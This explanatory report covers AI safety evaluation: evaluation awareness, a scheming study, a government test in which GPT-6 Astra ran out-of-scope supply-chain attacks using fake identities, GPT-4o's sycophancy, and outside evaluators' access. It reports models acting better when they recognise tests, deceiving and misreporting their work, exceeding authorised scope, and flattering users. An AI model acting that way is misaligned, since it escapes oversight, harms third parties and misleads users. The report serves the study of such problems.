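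The runs may not be independent either. If the researchers ran ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model behaves much the same way each time it sees a given scenario, they have learned about only ten situations, and the upper bound for ten clean runs is 26%.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Researchers write difficult scenarios because ordinary ones would produce too few failures to study. OpenAI cautions that its results in the exchange aren't "directly representative of real-world misbehavior". A 9% failure rate in blackmail scenarios doesn't mean that a model blackmails 9% of its users, since most of them make ordinary requests, such as for help with an email.

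But the bias can go the other way. A million people will get into situations that no researcher imagined, and businesses will connect the model to tools that the researchers never tried. Developers can reuse real conversations as tests, but those come from people talking to an older model, and people may trust a new one with different things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

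### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Evaluation awareness was a central difficulty in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with the evaluator Apollo Research.

The study was about scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Since nobody can observe secret aims directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. One rule requires the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't complete a task honestly.

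Other researchers had built the tests separately from the training situations, so that the models couldn't pass by memorising answers. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This result could come from a model that had stopped deceiving people or from one that had become better at noticing tests. The trained models did notice tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions rarer. Awareness of being tested therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

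OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. OpenAI says the two tests use different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and that it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is evaluation awareness. Another is that falsely claiming to have finished a job may have little to do with scheming, so rules against scheming might not do much to prevent it. The bank should care more about the ChatGPT test, because its customers need to know whether the chatbot has really cancelled a stolen card.

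OpenAI found that ordinary training to make models more capable also makes them more aware of being tested, so it expected the problem to grow. Forkast reported that by 2026 Apollo was finding signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. In an experiment at AISI, an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

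In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so the runs it recognises carry no information about how it behaves the rest of the time. At a recognition rate of 41.1%, only about 177 of 300 clean runs would count, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to a tolerable 1.7%. But if the model recognised 99% of its tests, only three runs would count, and the bound would be 63%. The measured rate of awareness may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

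Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that don't think they are being watched. Mallen is more optimistic, and told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

### A result about a model that customers don't receive

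AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September 2026. The model had a security task in a simulation, with some software out of scope. In 29.2% of runs, it still carried out a complete supply-chain attack on that software (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Such an attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. During the attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

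OpenAI had tested much the same tendency. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The two tests rank the models in opposite order:

| | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | Completed a supply-chain attack (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
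| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Luck is a poor explanation for Astra's 0%. If its true rate in OpenAI's test had been 29.2%, even 20 runs would all have come out clean only about once in a thousand times. (Luck could explain the gap between the two older models. AISI's percentages fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, and in that case GPT-5.5's zero would still allow a true rate of 6%.)

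A likelier explanation is that OpenAI had fixed the failure it knew about. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues from other results that OpenAI's safety training resembles "whack-a-mole", where removing one bad behaviour leaves the underlying problem in place. The reversal is consistent with that argument but could have other causes. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is a better hacker than Sol, so it would complete more of them even if both models were equally likely to try. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the reversal.

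Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which looks like good behaviour and which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The critical post cites another AISI figure, of up to 12% when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

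AISI ran its test with the cyber classifiers off, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour, so none of these figures measures how often a customer's copy of Astra would attack anyone. Applying the 29.2% to the product would be an abstraction error in Brundage and colleagues' sense. If the bank built its chatbot on Astra, the chatbot could not tamper with anybody's software, because it can only read help pages, look up balances and cancel cards.

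The result is still useful to anyone deciding how much to rely on the safeguards. If the model rarely attempted such attacks, a gap in the filters would matter less. The result also matters to a developer's own staff, who may use a model with fewer filters than customers get. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but says the main limitation of its test is that the model may have been aware of the simulation.

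### Testing the safeguards and putting the evidence together

The researchers then test the system again, this time with all its safeguards switched on. Specialists try to make it do things it should refuse to do, and record how much skill and time they need. They should also check how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a business will be tempted to loosen a filter that often annoys its customers. In the 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two government institutes obtained answers that the safeguards "should have prevented", and said this was consistent with earlier research on such systems.

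OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the company's own tests and on attempts by internal and external testers. The result is relative to an older model, so it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to jailbreak the new one.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for signs of misalignment whenever an outside customer has it use tools. But OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than Sol's, meaning that it is harder to tell what the model is doing. This weakens both the monitoring and some of the propensity tests. The covert-action study relied on reading and trusting the models' reasoning, and OpenAI warned at the time that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people can't follow.

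Developers also present this evidence in documents other than the system card. In a risk report, the developer explains what danger remains and why it considers that danger acceptable. A safety case goes furthest, because the developer must argue for a conclusion about safety, and readers can challenge any step of the argument.

The simplest safety case is that a model is unable to do the harm in question. In 2024, AISI published a template for showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A developer can make this argument for a weak model using capability tests alone, without knowing anything about the model's tendencies. After Zero Energy, that argument would be hard to make for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has to argue instead that the model won't attack anyone or that the safeguards will stop it. For the first claim, it has two test results: 0% on its own test and 29.2% on a government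 test.

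## One failure examined by both methods

AI ethics practitioners and alignment researchers would both have had good reason to hold back an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

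OpenAI followed that short first account with a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In both, the company is explaining its own mistake, but in the second it is fairly frank and admits that some staff had noticed something wrong before the launch.

### What OpenAI tested before the launch

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

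An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{frank}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w.$$

Training favours the frank answer as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at 0.2, one increase of 0.05 doesn't change which answer training favours, but three such increases bring *w* to 0.35, and training starts to favour flattery.

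OpenAI then put the new model through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Didn't block the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it | Whether the answers were good for them |
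| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy; some worried more about tone and style |

OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite a few people's unease because trial users had responded well, and it now says this was the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and the company overruled it after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, though liking a chatbot and returning to it are different measures, since people may return because it is useful or because it agrees with them.

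Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees doubted qualitative evidence, but in this case the testers turned out to be right. However, OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine. If they often do, deferring to them would stop many harmless launches.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes. Staff can now cite a written commitment, although it doesn't set a threshold for blocking a launch. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its own actions, which is at least consistent with the promise.

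### What each occupation could have added

An alignment researcher would probably have started with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because rewarding approval can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to please people without helping them. The researcher could then have run a propensity evaluation by sending the old and new versions the same messages from users who are clearly in the wrong and counting how often each version takes the user's side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from, say, 51% to 60%, they would need about 475 answers from each version, which a computer could collect in an afternoon.

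An ethics practitioner would have asked who was using ChatGPT for personal advice and which of them would be worst off if it agreed with them. OpenAI admits that such advice wasn't a primary focus for it at the time. She might have listed someone in a manic episode, or someone with an eating disorder. During the update, a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

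She would also have had reason to distrust the average result of the A/B test. If the update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, but a trial of 5,000 people would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. Even if it included one, that person's rating would be one among thousands and might well be a thumbs-up.

Then she would have asked how long the harm takes to develop. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations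 with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Since the first signs came before the April update, restoring the previous version can't have removed the whole problem. The count is a good reason to look for this kind of harm, but it doesn't measure how common the harm is, because reporters can't tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway or how many cases they missed.

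### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested both models and people. They first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, and had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Models' endorsement rate | Human endorsement rate |
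|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | "48% higher" than people's | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is apparently a difference in percentage points. It is the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, and one of those comes from a comparison where the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On general advice, a 48-point difference would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%.

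The rates also exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts. If it endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about 670, or roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. This is much less alarming than 47%, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral answer as approval.

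Cheng and colleagues report that their result held with other human baselines, including the judgements of online crowdworkers, which matters because Reddit users may be harsh judges. A bigger limitation is that companies have since replaced the models tested. In August 2025, OpenAI reported, based on its own assessment, that GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements" in reducing sycophancy.

### What agreement does to people

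Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or rejected that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, over eight turns. They all rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic answers:

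| | First set of imagined dilemmas (804 people) | Second set (801 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were much smaller when the conflict was real, but one short conversation still produced them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

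People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use the model again. An A/B test that measured either would have favoured the sycophantic model, as OpenAI's did.

In one experiment, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones with the same content did not differ significantly in their effect on people's judgement. Some of OpenAI's testers were worried about the tone of the April update, but if the company had only made the new model less gushing, it might have gone on agreeing with people just as often and done just as much harm.

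The effects held after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so disaggregated testing by age or gender probably would not have identified a group that needed special protection. However, experiments with about 800 people each can't rule out a rare and severe reaction in a small group, such as people prone to delusions.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical answers making people more contrite rather than from sycophantic answers making them more stubborn. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and a person who was in the right may not owe anyone an apology. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether anyone later made up with a friend.

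### What happens over a month

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

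Four people at OpenAI helped write the paper, and its first version appeared a month before the sycophantic update. The company evidently had people who knew how to study users over time, but it says its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that is more relevant to the April update because the researchers changed the model's personality directly. To make Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, more or less "relationship-seeking", they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. The 2,028 British adults in the trial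 were each assigned to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

Relationship-seeking is different from sycophancy, since a warm friend can still tell you that you are wrong. But training a model on users' approval could easily produce both.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and, afterwards, about 6 points more interested in AI companionship. The researchers found no difference in emotional or social health.

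These results suggest that a longer A/B test wouldn't have been enough. The gap in engagement closed by about 0.36 points per session, so a month-long trial would still have favoured the relationship-seeking model. If the gap had kept closing at that rate, which nobody has tested, it would have taken another 11 or 12 sessions to disappear. After the April update, OpenAI promised to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. If ChatGPT's users behave like these participants, OpenAI would have to track satisfaction for more than six weeks, and the scores would still not reflect users' growing attachment.

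Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Their odds ratio of 1.28 implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The evidence is fairly weak (p = .025 on a one-sided test). "Wanting" here also covers sadness at the end of a conversation, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Most people would be a little sad about losing access even if they weren't dependent on the AI.

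The most relationship-seeking version was less appealing than a moderate one and produced less attachment. OpenAI's users may have objected so quickly in April 2025 because the flattery was crude. A model that flattered them a little less might have stayed in use for months.

### What each method missed

Counting endorsements would have revealed the change in GPT-4o faster than any study of people. But a count doesn't establish how much agreement is too much. If an alignment researcher had reported a rise from 51% to 60%, a product manager could reasonably have asked who was worse off, especially since users liked the new version. Researchers can answer that question from the experiments with people, some of whom stopped apologising. Counting endorsements in single answers would also miss an attachment that takes weeks to form.

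Studies of people have a different weakness. Participants often can't tell when a model is being sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many participants called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". An ethics practitioner who interviewed satisfied ChatGPT users in April 2025 might have concluded that it gave balanced advice. To detect the sycophancy, she would have needed to read the conversations or see how the model answered people who were clearly in the wrong.

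Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages them to starve themselves or forge a signature, so Cheng and colleagues tested the more dangerous requests only on models and designed the human experiments to minimise risk. Automated tests also cover far more prompts and models. Sending 11,587 prompts to 11 models produces over 127,000 answers, whereas the experiment with real conflicts compared two versions of a chatbot.

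OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. It could have run a four-week trial on each, but recruitment and analysis would have taken much of the remaining time. Saving such trials for big changes in personality would have excluded the April update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. It would be safer to count endorsements for every update and run a trial with people whenever the count changes.

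### Why the case suits both groups

Sycophancy is an unusually good subject for both alignment researchers and ethics practitioners. The researchers can trace it to a flaw in training, the practitioners can study the ordinary users it harms, and both can work from the same conversations.

An alignment researcher may find much less to examine in the bank's hiring tool. If it scores applications with a fixed formula, it has no hidden tendencies to uncover and can't behave differently during a test. The bank would learn most of what it needs from the selection rates, the recruiters and rejected applicants.

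An ethics practitioner may have just as little to add to a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most users never ask about the subject, and interviews are unlikely to include anyone planning an attack. The victims might never have used the product. The developer needs biologists who can judge whether the model's answers would get an attacker past the difficult steps.

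## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Any customer of a bank can show that its chatbot misquotes a fee, but an outsider would need the model developer's own test results to find out whether the developer already knew about such mistakes. The developer decides who sees those results and usually has some say in what those people publish.

### What an outsider can establish with each kind of access

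| Access | What the assessor gets | What she can establish | What she still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers get it | That a failure happens, and which kinds of question set it off | That it affects hardly any real customers |
| Testing before release | An early version of the model, sometimes with safeguards off | What the model can do, and some of what it tends to do | That the released product behaves differently |
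| Document review | Internal reports, written answers, some interviews | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | That the developer left something out |
| Embedded work on a set question | Selected models, data, records and staff | Whether a particular claim holds up | That there is a worse problem elsewhere in the company |
| Employee-like access | Most internal systems, and colleagues to ask | How the company works from day to day, including problems nobody asked about | That the company is deliberately hiding something |

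The last two rows describe embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer's premises or systems under an access agreement.

An outside evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. Three had no company involvement, all of them assessments of downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. With the weights, an evaluator can run any test she likes, but she still learns nothing about how the developer trained the model or monitors it.

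OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of scheming, hacking and planning of laboratory work, among other things. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review one of its risk reports, and METR got internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

A developer that grants this kind of access can still get a bad review, though a reviewer who works from documents can criticise only the ones she is given. METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

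METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information could be disclosed, METR wrote one public report.

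Most outside assessments involve much less access than this. According to Brundage and colleagues, in January 2026 most still relied on publicly available information and products. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. When developers shared more, they used one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom saw. Developers also had a lot of influence over when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

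Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider current best practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally, and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

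Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their proposal would create demand for audits that their employers could expect to carry out. The gaps they describe are still real.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published in The Indian Express, both companies were privately asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October.

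The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

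CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the stricter terms OpenAI had set that summer for a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Each non-profit sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company says it has fixed them.

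OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether the company has removed findings. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI had also given METR and Redwood access to its offices for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. They may well be right, but changes in tone and emphasis can matter a lot to readers who remember only the general impression.

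### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third tier, which gives it employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

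OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI |
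| Data | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, and monitoring systems with the behaviour they flagged |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to a critic |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo has told OpenAI |
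| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto | None over METR's findings | None over unfavourable findings, but OpenAI has to confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

If all six of its people work full time, Apollo will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, compared with about six person-weeks for the summer pilot. It has to assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests cause models to attempt it, whether models have attempted it during OpenAI's own use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. It will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess.

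The other three assessors also have specific tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a further test of the monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

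Anthropic's agreement is better for finding problems nobody thought to ask about. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, since banks can't choose their inspectors as Anthropic did. METR's access seems closest to the second assurance level, because it covers the whole company and METR can check statements against internal systems. Six people with company laptops probably couldn't rule out deliberate deception, especially if they didn't know which systems to look in.

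Access also varies a good deal within each company. Anthropic can still stop SecureBio from publishing, so a headline about evaluators with "employee-level access" applies only to METR. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic has kept back. CNA says METR can't see customer data, privileged information or model architecture, whereas UA.News says Anthropic can have METR remove these from its reports.

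### Who evaluators can talk to

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Several researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

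An invented example shows why the list matters. Suppose 10 of a company's 500 researchers know that a monitor often fails, and the company picks 30 of the 500 at random for interviews. Each of the ten has a 94% chance of being left off the list, so the chance that the evaluators meet none of them is about

$$\left(1-\frac{30}{500}\right)^{10}\approx 0.54.$$

A company that wanted to hide the problem wouldn't pick at random, and could make the chance 100%. An evaluator with access to internal messages might find a complaint about the monitor but not know whom to ask about it.

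OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

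There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation of what employees say, since staff can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a published rumour could seriously damage a company. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

An employee who has found something worrying may not want the company to know about the conversation, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported.

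The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invites OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

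OpenAI answered on 9 October with a longer statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter, that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

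Outsiders can't settle this dispute, since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three say they haven't seen it. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because people who don't know which conversation was unacceptable may have fewer conversations.

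### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's study at Anthropic shows that an outsider with deep access can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

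METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

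METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If Anthropic's speed doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

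Outsiders could have learned some of this without METR, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, but 1.7 is well within METR's interval. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models matter more than this comparison suggests, because someone who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump.

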